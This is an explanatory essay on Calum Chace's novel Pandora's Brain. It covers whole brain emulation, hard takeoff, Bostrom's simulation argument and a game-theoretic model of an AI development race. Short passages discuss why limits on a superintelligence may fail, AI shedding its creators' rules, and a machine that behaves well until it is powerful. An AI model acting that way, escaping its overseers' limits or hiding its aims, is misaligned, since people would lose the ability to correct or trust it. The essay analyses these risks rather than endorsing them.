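# Pandora's Brain: Calum Chace's novel about an uploaded mind that becomes superintelligent

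## The author, the book and the plot

*Pandora's Brain* is a techno-thriller by the British writer Calum Chace about a student whose mind ends up running on a computer. He is the first of his kind, and governments have to decide what to do about him. Chace published the book himself in the mid-2010s after a long career in business. He later wrote non-fiction about artificial intelligence and, in 2021, a sequel called *Pandora's Oracle*.

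The story is about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. Chace gives this role to a shy young man with a girlfriend and a family, whereas fiction usually gives it to a machine whose motives nobody can understand.

### Chace before the novel

Chace read Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and J. G. Ballard as a young boy, and at around the same time he decided that he wanted to study philosophy at Oxford. In an essay for Nikola Danaylov's Singularity Weblog, published in March 2015, he admits that he still has no idea where the ambition came from. It may have been something his father said, but his father died when Chace was nine and he never got to ask. (The hero of the novel has also lost his father, and the father's work sets off the plot. Chace doesn't connect the two in the essay.)

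He got his place at Oxford, where his tutor was a leading authority on Aristotle who, to Chace's lasting surprise, loved inventing alien worlds. In one, intelligent creatures reproduce by cloning, and the student has to say how they would understand the difference between a parent and a child. In another, everyone lives forever and accepts that every part of their body and mind will change over thousands of years. The student has to say whether such people would have a concept of personal identity at all.

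Chace took his view of science fiction's purpose from these tutorials. He thinks philosophy deals with questions that would also belong to science if anyone could run the experiments. Philosophers have only intuitions and logic to work with, and a good science fiction story can test an intuition. His main example is the transporter in *Star Trek*, which beams people down to a planet. Is the person who arrives you, or only a copy? If the machine sends you to two places at once, which of the two gets to go home to your family? Chace's hero faces almost the same situation, with a brain scanner in place of the transporter. Chace wrote the essay while promoting the novel, so it is a fair guide to his aims for the book.

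Chace spent thirty years in business between Oxford and the novel. He worked as a journalist, marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, and co-wrote *The Internet Start-Up Bible*, which Random House published in 2000. He retired in 2012 to concentrate on writing, though he continued to do some work as a chairman and coach for growing companies.

At some point he also read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would overtake human intelligence within decades. Chace's mind "exploded", Danaylov (2015) writes in *Calum Chace on Pandora's Brain*, the write-up of a 70-minute interview. Chace said in the interview that AI is coming and nobody can stop it, and that it could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so it is sensible to try to influence how it turns out.

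On his Goodreads author page, *Calum Chace*, Chace lists Greg Egan, Nick Bostrom and "lots of others" as influences. Egan is an Australian novelist, many of whose characters are minds running as software. Bostrom is a philosopher who has written about superintelligence and the possibility that our world is a computer simulation. A reader who knew both men's work could guess much of the plot.

### When the book came out

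Sources give different publication dates for *Pandora's Brain*. Goodreads lists 4 February 2014, and Chace also dates the novel to 2014 in *Free review copies of Pandora's Oracle*. LibraryThing lists a 412-page edition published by Three Cs in 2014. But the book's own copyright page, which also names Three Cs as publisher, gives 2015 as the date of first publication.

Other evidence favours 2015. The author's note beneath the Singularity Weblog essay of 14 March 2015 describes Chace as having "just published" the novel. The audiobook, read by Joe Hempel and nearly nine and a half hours long, went on sale at Audible on 21 August 2015, and the earliest reader review on Goodreads dates from the end of that month. Chace gave the date as 2014 when he announced the sequel several years later, so he could easily have misremembered. An early edition may also have appeared in 2014, with the proper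 launch the following spring, which would make both dates correct.

The difference matters slightly for anyone tracing where the ideas came from. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide readership, appeared in the summer of 2014, so the novel came before it if published in February 2014 and after it if published in early 2015. The order deserves little weight, though, because Bostrom had been publishing papers on the same themes for more than a decade.

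Chace took his title from the Greek myth of Pandora, who opens a jar and releases every evil into the world, leaving only hope inside. The epigraph is from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who began warning the public about AI in 2014. On his own page for the novel, Chace recommends it to fans of Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, and to readers of Kurzweil and other futurists. Young adults are also among the intended readers in the Goodreads blurb.

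That blurb opens with the claim that around half of AI researchers expect a conscious AI, at or beyond human level, by 2050. It adds that if they are right, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which a machine mind improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. An intelligence explosion doesn't require consciousness, since a program could redesign itself repeatedly without feeling anything. Chace puts the two together, which is natural enough in a story where the machine used to be a person.

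### From the video game to the kidnapping

Chace's published plot summary stops just before the ending and omits the most important event in the middle, the hero's death. Readers revealed both on Goodreads, Audible and LibraryThing, and their accounts agree on the main points but differ on some details.

The novel opens in the middle of a Maya battle that turns out to be a video game. Matt, the hero, and his friend Carl then discuss the technological singularity, the point after which, on some accounts, machine intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. Similar conversations occur throughout the book. One Goodreads reviewer, who didn't much mind them, called them "info dumps" and described the main characters stopping at intervals to discuss AI and what it means to be human.

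Matt Metcalf lives near London. According to a listener named Brian, who reviewed the audiobook on Audible, Matt's father has died in a car accident. He had worked on neurobiology and brain scanning, and Matt decides to study the same subjects. In Chace's summary, Matt then discovers that his father was involved in research that could lead to the world's first conscious machine.

The characters consider mapping a brain from extremely thin shavings of tissue. A Goodreads reviewer called Jim complained that this method was crude. He gave up a little over four hours into the recording, so Chace must introduce the technique in the first half, well before Matt has any personal need of it. Another Audible listener, Annie, remembered Matt and his father as both working on AI, but in Chace's summary, which is presumably more reliable, the father is the researcher and Matt is the son who starts asking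 questions.

The questions get Matt kidnapped. Two groups are trying to build a conscious machine, one led by a billionaire and the other backed by the US military, and Matt is caught between them. Chace doesn't specify which group takes him. AdonisGuilfoyle, a LibraryThing reviewer, writes that he is kidnapped by "two warring AI researchers". This might mean each side holds him at some point, or it might just be a loose description from a reader who had lost patience with the book.

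The billionaire is described as Russian on Chace's website and as an "internet billionaire" on Goodreads, and he could be both. Two Goodreads reviewers of the audiobook, Todd Oliver and Alex Mu, criticized the accent Hempel gives to a character named Ivan. Ivan is quite likely the billionaire, though neither reviewer identifies him.

Sarah Stevens, also writing on Goodreads, explains why the characters hurry to build something they fear. Those who understand the danger feel they have no choice but to race, because somebody is going to succeed and a rival might not bother with safeguards. Chace, speaking for himself, told Danaylov something similar.

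Then there is a series of murders, whose victims Chace doesn't name, and what he calls "a dramatic seaborne rescue operation". AdonisGuilfoyle mentions a chapter of gunfire aboard a luxury yacht, which is probably the rescue. Matt is almost certainly the person rescued, since he is the one in captivity and Jim thought it ludicrous for anyone to run such risks for him.

### Matt's death and his life as software

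Up to this point the book is mostly a chase. In June 2020 a Goodreads reader wrote that the first half could have had any subject as its background, and that only the second half was really about AI. Another reader drew the line later, giving the last third five stars and everything before it three. They probably both noticed the same change, which comes when Matt dies and carries on as an uploaded mind.

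In an August 2020 Goodreads review, Bill White says that a young man dies and a scan of him goes into a computer to keep his mind alive. An accident may have killed him, since a reader called John praised how well Matt copes with events "before and after the accident", unless John meant the father's car crash. A third reader, Nathan, asked whether a dying person offered the chance to upload would take it. That sounds as if Matt, or someone close to him, faces the choice while Matt is still alive, but Nathan doesn't say so.

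The procedure is mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation. It means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) similarly describes scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer, and he adds a further step in which the resulting processes are enhanced. The resulting mind is called an upload, and Matt is one from this point in the story.

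The "first conscious machine" of the publicity is the hero, Matt, a dead student whose mind has been uploaded, rather than a program that engineers wrote from scratch. In his author's note from March 2015, Chace calls the novel a story about the first artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason across the whole range of subjects that people can. Two phrases in the blurb also make more sense once readers know that Matt dies. Chace promises that Matt will discover an upside that includes immortality and godlike powers, and that he will become "both the symbol and the victim" of a global struggle.

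The reader from June 2020 found it unbelievable that Matt's family adapt to his new condition, and even become enthusiastic about it, so quickly. The complaint is reasonable, because a family that has just lost Matt might be expected to wonder for longer whether the upload is really him. Chace had spent tutorials at Oxford on what makes somebody the same person over time.

Two descriptions of the first book give different impressions of how intelligent Matt becomes. William Hertling, a novelist who also writes about AI, endorsed it on Chace's site with a checklist that included "Hard takeoff singularity? Check." A hard takeoff is a rise from human-level to far greater machine intelligence within hours, days or weeks, too fast for people to respond. In Chace's publicity for the sequel, however, Matt's captors reach him before he can achieve "a fraction of his potential". Both descriptions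 could be accurate if Matt's intelligence grows quickly but someone stops him early. A reader who expects a fully developed superintelligence may find one that has barely begun to develop.

### The General Assembly and the twist

By now Matt is the subject of an international argument about how to approach the technology. The argument reaches the United Nations General Assembly, which makes what Chace calls a "landmark decision". He doesn't reveal what it is, writing only that it forces Matt into a fateful decision of his own, which sparks the final twist.

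The word "forces" suggests that the outcome goes against Matt, or at least leaves him with no comfortable option. Annie writes on Audible that things do not end up well for anyone, which supports this reading. The states may be deciding whether he can go on running, and on what terms, but this is a guess that neither Chace's summary nor the readers' accounts confirm.

The fullest account of the twist is a single sentence in Rich Maneri's Goodreads review of February 2017. He says that the world of the novel is a simulation, and that "they" must "re-spawn Matt into a historical person" or else shut it down. He doesn't say who "they" are. Presumably they run the simulation and would somehow have to switch it off if they left Matt where he is.

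Other readers back up parts of this. Lori, also on Goodreads, opened her review by wondering whether our world is real or simulated, and whether the being that watches us is a god or a programmer. Jozsef listed simulation among the book's three big subjects. Teressa loved that the story ended with Matt "going back in time". This could be the same ending, because if the simulators can run the past, putting Matt into the life of a historical person would look just like time travel to him and to a reader.

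Chace draws here on an idea that Bostrom made famous. Bostrom's simulation argument is that one of three claims is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a computer simulation. The argument doesn't establish the third claim by itself, but the novel, if Maneri has it right, makes it a fact about Matt's world.

None of the reviewers who described the ending named the historical person. The ending may refer back to the first page, where a Maya battle turned out to be running on a computer, but this is an inference. The book opens by revealing one simulated world and closes by revealing a much larger one, which looks like a deliberate frame, and Maneri's "re-spawn" is a gamer's word for a character coming back after being killed. Neither Chace's summary nor the reviews make this connection, though, and nothing in them shows that Matt's new life is a Maya one.

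Some people found the ending sudden and unexpected. An Audible listener felt that the story stopped abruptly and oddly just when a climax seemed due, and AdonisGuilfoyle compared the conclusion to *Star Trek*. Another reader suspected, correctly, that Chace was leaving room for a sequel. His description of *Pandora's Oracle* begins with a rather different account of Matt's fate, in which a group inside the US intelligence services has captured the uploaded mind and frozen it.

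## Uploading a mind as the route to superintelligence

Matt can become superintelligent only because somebody scans his brain first. Chace had both a literary and a technical reason for taking that route.

The literary reason for using an upload is that it gives the superintelligence human motives. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. The philosopher Paul Thorn, who reviewed the book, gives the examples of computing pi and manufacturing paperclips. It would be hard to write a 400-page thriller around a hero with only a goal like that. An upload keeps the goals of the person it used to be, and readers have known Matt for a good part of the novel by the time he dies.

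The technical reason for choosing uploading is that copying a mind seems to take less understanding than designing one. In his own review of *Superintelligence*, Chace describes a "two-horse race" between whole brain emulation and conventional AI (machine learning, neural networks and so on). A novelist who believed that could choose either route, but only emulation would provide a human character.

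### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, is the fullest early account of uploading. Six years later, Bostrom discussed the method in *Superintelligence* as one of several possible paths to superintelligence.

Uploading starts with a dead brain. Technicians chemically preserve its fine structure, cut it into manageable pieces and image every piece under a microscope. Software then cleans up the images, traces each nerve cell through them, finds the synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another) and estimates how each synapse behaves. The results go into a database describing that particular brain. A computer uses the database to simulate the brain, calculating from moment to moment which cells fire and how that affects their neighbours. It also has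 to simulate a body, and probably some surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and something to move.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete list of a brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part changes, would be enough to upload a mind. Nobody would need to know how the brain produces thought, much as a clerk can copy a page in a language he can't read.

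The hypothesis depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There has to be some level of detail, between single atoms and whole brain regions, below which individual details stop mattering. If synapses are such a level, a program can replace the chemistry inside each one with a simple formula. If there is no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible. The rough consensus at the workshop was that an emulation would have to model at least the firing of individual cells, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Participants thought this would require images with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

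Jim complained on Goodreads about the slicing, which he remembered from the novel as "really thin scrapings". Chace's method was realistic, because researchers recently used almost the same one to map the nervous system of a male fruit fly. They cut it into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a human hair, and scanned again. This took seven electron microscopes a year, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Jim preferred the Human Connectome Project, but that relies mainly on MRI scans of living people, which can't pick out single neurons.

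Matt's death causes a more serious problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before the slicing, which is to record the brain's activity while its owner is alive. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how readily each cell fires or how its synapses change with use, and nobody can yet work these out reliably from structure alone. A student who dies unexpectedly would probably leave no such recordings, so whoever built the model would have to guess many of its settings.

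### Faster thinking, better thinking and a hard takeoff

If the model works anyway, the simplest way to make it superhuman is to run it on a faster computer. Thorn reports that Bostrom counts a mind that performs the same operations as a human one, but much faster, as a form of superintelligence.

The time an upload needs to think something through is the time a person would need divided by the speed-up. A year contains about 526,000 minutes, so at 10,000 times human speed an upload completes a year of thought in about 53 minutes, and a little over nine years of thought in an eight-hour working day. A question that takes a person five seconds to ask would last nearly 14 hours for the upload. Chace's review describes a hypothetical superintelligence that runs thousands or even millions of times faster than people. At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds.

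Matt has the same mind at any of these speeds. He could master a new science in a morning, but if a problem is beyond him because he can't hold enough of it in his head at once, extra centuries of thinking may not help. He also can't speed up the outside world, so an experiment on living cells takes as long as it did before.

Better thinking would require changes to the mind itself. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, lists the advantages that Bostrom expects digital minds to have: people can copy them, edit them and give them more memory. Copying produces more minds but doesn't make any of them think better. Editing might improve them, and an upload good enough to do the editing itself could set off an intelligence explosion.

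Bostrom has a formula for how fast this would go, which Brundage summarises:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of doing so. Human engineers supply the effort at first. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, and the effort grows as the system gets smarter. If the difficulty stays fixed, intelligence then grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, progress is steady, and if it rises any faster, progress slows down. A hard takeoff needs close to exponential growth, with each doubling taking days or less. If intelligence doubled only every ten years, governments would have plenty of time.

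Brundage also collects doubts about whether real systems would behave like this. The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence is a collection of many separate mental skills, so no single project could improve them all at once and leave everyone else behind. Katja Grace, a researcher who studied Bostrom's book closely, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that difficulty may grow exponentially, and points out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

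The makers of an upload copy a brain without understanding it, so Matt would wake up knowing no more about how his own mind works than any other student of neuroscience. To start an intelligence explosion, he would have to do the research that copying allowed everyone to skip. He could do it at enormous speed and test each change on a spare copy of himself, which would be a big advantage if computers are already fast when the first upload runs. An upload that ran more slowly than a living person would have little advantage.

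As Thorn summarizes the argument, a slow takeoff to superintelligence lets the people involved influence the machine's goals or stop the process altogether. In a hard takeoff, they would have to get everything right beforehand.

### Whether the upload is Matt

Chace raises the question early, through an essay on personal identity that belongs to Matt's friend Carl in chapter two.

The usual argument that the upload is Matt rests on psychological continuity, an idea that goes back to John Locke. On this view, a student is the same person as the schoolboy he was ten years ago, though his body has changed a good deal, because memories, habits and intentions link the two. A faithful enough scan preserves those links, so the upload remembers Matt's girlfriend, wants what Matt wanted and believes it is Matt. Gradual replacement, which Sandberg and Bostrom discuss as an alternative to slicing, makes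 the argument more vivid. If surgeons swapped Matt's neurons one at a time for devices that did the same job, it would be hard to say which operation killed him.

Uploading has the same problem as Chace's transporter example, because anyone who can make one upload can make two. If two uploads start from the same scan in separate rooms, each has an equally good claim to be Matt. They can't both be him, because they aren't each other, and one might learn Russian while the other is switched off. So continuity of memory and character can't be enough to make somebody the same person, since both uploads have it and at most one of them could be Matt.

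One reply is that continuity is enough for survival as long as there is no second copy. This gives the intuitive answer when there is a single upload, but it has the strange result that Matt's survival would depend on whether a technician had started another, even if the two copies never met.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave a better reply when he argued that strict identity isn't what people should care about. If both copies carry on Matt's mental life, then Matt has most of what matters in survival, twice over, even if neither copy is strictly him. Parfit's view fits the facts of the case better than the no-rival rule does, though it wouldn't help a girlfriend decide which copy to visit.

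Sandberg and Bostrom allow for both answers. Their highest level of success is an emulation that is either the same person as the original or a "surviving continuer" of him. Their practical test is whether the person facing the scan would have a rational, selfish reason to care what happens to the emulation. They set this level aside as too hard to study, and note that even a perfect material copy of a brain might fail to reach it.

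Engineers can at least check whether the program works like Matt's brain in particular. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model might write exactly like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Matt's mother could use that test to confirm that the upload has her son's memories, but the two-copies problem would be just as hard.

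The question of whether the upload is really Matt doesn't arise at first, because slicing destroys the original brain and leaves no living Matt to object that he is still here and the program is someone else. But an upload is a set of files, and whoever holds the files can copy them.

None of this affects how powerful the upload is. Two Matts would be at least as formidable as one, regardless of which one legally owns his property.

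### Consciousness and ability

Chace gives no source for the blurb's claim that half the field expects a conscious AI by 2050, but the figure very likely comes from a survey that Bostrom conducted while writing *Superintelligence*.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey on when a machine might be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 responses. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 overall, and 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most cited authors in the field.

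The date in the blurb is therefore reasonable, and a little cautious compared with the whole sample. The sample may lean towards enthusiasts, because seventy-two of the responses came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The survey doesn't support the word "conscious". Müller and Bostrom chose a definition based on behaviour, partly to avoid arguments about what intelligence is, so a respondent could give 2040 while believing that no machine will ever feel anything.

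Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success also distinguish an emulation that can hold down a human job from one that has experiences of its own. They think the first requires no strong philosophical assumptions, while the second requires at least the assumption that the same mental state can occur in different materials, such as silicon and cells.

If that is true, a faithful upload would probably be conscious, since it reproduces the workings of a conscious brain. The same argument gives no reason to expect consciousness in a program built some other way, however capable it is. Chace's choice of an upload as the first conscious machine is therefore defensible. But the upload would not necessarily be the first machine to undergo an intelligence explosion, because an unconscious program could do so earlier and a conscious upload could never become more intelligent than it was at the start.

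Experts at the time didn't expect a hard takeoff either. Müller and Bostrom asked them how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level. Two years is much longer than a hard takeoff would last, but the median answer was only 10%. It rose to 75% for within thirty years. The most cited authors gave 5% and 50%.

The same respondents could pick any number of research approaches from a list of those that might contribute most to human-level machines. Overall, 29% picked whole brain emulation. The share was 46% among the conference-goers and zero among the most cited authors.

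### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

The largest complete brain map to date is of the fruit fly, published in September 2026. It covers the brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. AI did much of the tracing. The reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement by MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that took part.

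A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent fish reconstructions at around $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing one human brain would cost more than eight trillion dollars, and the team estimates that the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Costs may well keep falling, but in late 2025 the largest human sample at this resolution was about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells.

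Researchers have simulated larger brains than they have mapped, because a simulation can fill gaps in the data with estimates. Some have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, using heavily simplified neurons. The most notable simulation for biological detail is of a mouse cortex, which American and Japanese teams ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in November 2025. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), the Japanese partner, gives its size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire reports that the researchers built the model from general databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any one mouse's brain. The simulation is also slow, though the only figure for its speed comes from a blog post. In *Simulation of How Brain Works*, Liarokapis (2025) writes that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. At that rate,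 an upload would need about 32 years for a year of thought.

The closest thing to Matt's upload so far is a simulated fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on an investment site, explains that the fly can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. An upload of Matt with the same limitation might remember his life up to the scan, but it couldn't learn anything afterwards, let alone teach itself to be smarter.

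Research on human brains is also attracting funding. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model would imitate how brains behave rather than rebuild one particular person's brain cell by cell.

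Meanwhile the most capable AI systems have come from the rival approach in Chace's race. Engineers trained these neural networks on vast quantities of text and other data, without scanning a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Gregg Kellogg, who was reading the novel and *Superintelligence* side by side in June 2016, wrote on Goodreads that rapid progress in narrow AI might leave emulation behind. He was right about that, although he also couldn't see a clear path to general AI by any other route.

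## The race, the United Nations vote and the simulated world

The race that drives the novel's plot is between the two groups that want Matt, rather than between brain emulation and conventional AI.

### Why frightened people build it anyway

The characters race because they expect a less careful rival to win if they don't, as Stevens noted on Goodreads. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses what happens when every team in a race is under similar pressure.

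In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

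Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. (They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was.) If a team trims its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now win with a riskier machine. Gain and cost balance when

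s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If that is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one in two. A third team raises it to two in three.

This is a problem for the characters' reasoning. A team that enters the race because it trusts itself more than its rivals adds one more competitor, and it then has the same incentive to cut corners as everyone else, even though no team in the model is reckless by temperament. A newcomer that didn't care about winning might behave better, but the model gives every team the same enmity toward its rivals.

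Knowing more makes things worse. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When every team can see the others' capability, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, its safety level can be at most 0.1 if it is to stay ahead, because the runner-up would drop every precaution to catch up. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks. The race is always safest in the model when teams know no one's capability, including their own, although mildly hostile rivals can be better off with full openness than with private knowledge. The novel's two groups are fighting over the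 same student, so they presumably know a fair amount about each other, and they are not on good terms.

None of this makes a race inevitable. The teams end up at the equilibrium because each decides alone, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest they could avoid it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects, or agreeing to be more careful than they would be at the equilibrium. The model also can't show that staying out of a race is impossible, because it assumes that every team is already in one and can choose only how careful to be.

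It is harder to say whether rivals could check that everyone was keeping an agreement. Inspectors would need to see what each team can do, and that information would increase the danger if the agreement collapsed. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

A commenter on LessWrong's page *ai arms race* questioned the assumption that safety slows a team down, since an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all. That seems right for faults that show up early, such as a robot walking into walls, but it is less reassuring about a machine that behaves well until it is powerful. The commenter also proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

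### Stopping it or steering it

In his 2015 interview with Danaylov, Chace said that, for better or worse, AI "can't be stopped". He proposed planning for it and funding "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare.

The advice is sensible, but "can't be stopped" is ambiguous. Perhaps no government could prevent every laboratory in the world from ever building a superintelligence, but governments might still be able to delay one by twenty years. That delay would matter a lot to anyone who thinks the safety research is unfinished.

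In his review of *Superintelligence*, Chace accepts most of Bostrom's case. He agrees that people should take the prospect very seriously, and he answers "Amen to that" to a passage comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb. In his account of the book, people could try to limit what a superintelligence can do or try to set its goals. Bostrom expects limits to fail before long, and there would be little point in having such a machine if nobody ever let it use its full abilities. Somebody would therefore have to specify its goals correctly and then make them permanent.

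Chace can't see why a mind that lives for aeons, and discovers things about physics and consciousness that people can't guess at, would keep obeying the rules it was given when it was created. "Surely our instructions will quickly become redundant", he writes. He adds that Bostrom is much smarter than he is and that he hopes Bostrom is right.

Bostrom's answer is that a mind judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. A machine that wants to protect people has a reason to keep that goal, because it can foresee that it would protect fewer of them without it. New physics wouldn't change that. Chace talks about rules, which a clever mind might find a way around, whereas a goal is what the mind uses its cleverness to achieve. But a narrower version of Chace's doubt remains, because goals depend on concepts that new discoveries can make inadequate. A machine told to protect every person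 would have to decide whether two copies of Matt are one person or two, and its builders may never have considered the question.

Jim, the Goodreads reviewer who gave up halfway through the novel, remembered a brief mention of one safeguard, in which two identical machines check each other. That would catch a hardware fault but would be much less useful against bad intentions, since identical machines would start out with the same ones.

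### Whether a decent person would make a safer superintelligence

Matt brings the conscience of a likeable student with him, and one Goodreads reader thought the novel played out "one less frightening AI scenario".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sees some advantages to this route. An emulation would plausibly inherit human motives, so nobody would have to program kindness into it. People might also predict its behaviour better than that of an alien program, because they have long practice with other people.

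His reasons against are stronger than they first look. People aren't reliably safe, least of all with power that nobody can check. Human motivation is a complicated product of evolution that nobody properly understands, and it might not survive a huge increase in intelligence. Research on emulation could also help somebody else build an AI that uses the brain's methods without any particular person's values.

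For Matt, the enhancement problem is the worst. An upgrade might make him quicker at mathematics and slightly less bothered by other people's pain, and the upgraded Matt might see nothing wrong. Chace's doubt about permanent rules applies better to an upload than to a machine with one fixed goal, since people do abandon values they grew up with when they learn more. Engineers could test each upgrade by running a copy of Matt through staged temptations, but the copy would probably be conscious, and they would be deceiving and possibly tormenting it.

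A decent person still seems a better starting point than a program built to make as many paperclips as possible, but the advantage is greatest at first, and every upgrade could reduce it.

### What the General Assembly decides

The states in the novel have to decide how far to trust this kind of mind, and Chace describes the possible downside as "immediate extinction, or worse". He keeps their decision secret, and none of the readers on Goodreads describes the resolution or the voting. In July 2017, one of them praised the ideas about public acceptance of AI, so the novel probably includes some wider argument around the vote.

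The Assembly is a slightly odd choice. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget, whereas the Security Council can bind states. An Assembly vote couldn't switch Matt off by itself, but it could still force him to act if whoever controlled his hardware intended to comply, or if he took the result as a sign of how the world would treat him.

The real General Assembly had done nothing so dramatic by late 2026. It adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, as UN News reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft that supports both bodies, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).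 This time the vote was divided, 79 to 57, and the United States and the European Union objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 and adds that the full Assembly will take up the draft in December. The draft leaves out military uses of AI, so it would have little effect on the group in the novel that the US military backs.

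### The simulation argument

The novel's simulated world draws on Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* The paper assumes that a computer running the right program could have experiences, which would make a conscious upload possible.

Bostrom then estimates that simulating every human mind in history, which he calls an ancestor simulation, might take up to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 operations a second, so it could run the whole simulation in about a millionth of a second. The simulated physical world would only have to look right to the people in it, and the program could fill in fine detail whenever somebody used a microscope.

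He concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost no civilization at our level survives long enough to be able to run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost no civilization that reaches that stage runs a significant number of them.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The formula behind this gives the fraction of observers with human-type experiences who are simulated:

fraction simulated = (f × N) ÷ (f × N + 1)

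Here f is the fraction of civilizations that reach the advanced stage, N is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs, and the 1 stands for the original history that every civilization lives through. Suppose 1% of civilizations reach the stage and run an average of 1,000 simulations each. A hundred civilizations would then produce 1,000 simulated histories alongside their 100 original ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, 1,000 in every 1,100 observers are simulated, or about 91%.

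The fraction stays small only if f × N is well below 1. With computers that powerful, N would be enormous unless nearly everyone who could run simulations chose not to, so either f is close to zero or almost nobody is interested. If neither is true, nearly all observers are simulated, and people who can't tell whether they are simulated should believe that they very probably are. Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among these three possibilities.

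Matt's upload should shift that balance for the people in the novel, because it shows them that minds can run on computers and brings their civilization closer to the stage in question. Bostrom goes further in the paper, arguing that if we ever start running ancestor simulations ourselves, we will have strong evidence against the first two claims and will have to accept the third.

A serious objection to this kind of counting is that it can also lead to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, a paper listed on the website *The Simulation Argument*, concerns Boltzmann brains, conscious brain-states that form by chance out of random matter and have a lifetime of false memories. They are extremely rare, but in a vast enough universe they could outnumber simulated people. Anyone who reasons by counting should then conclude that they are a Boltzmann brain.

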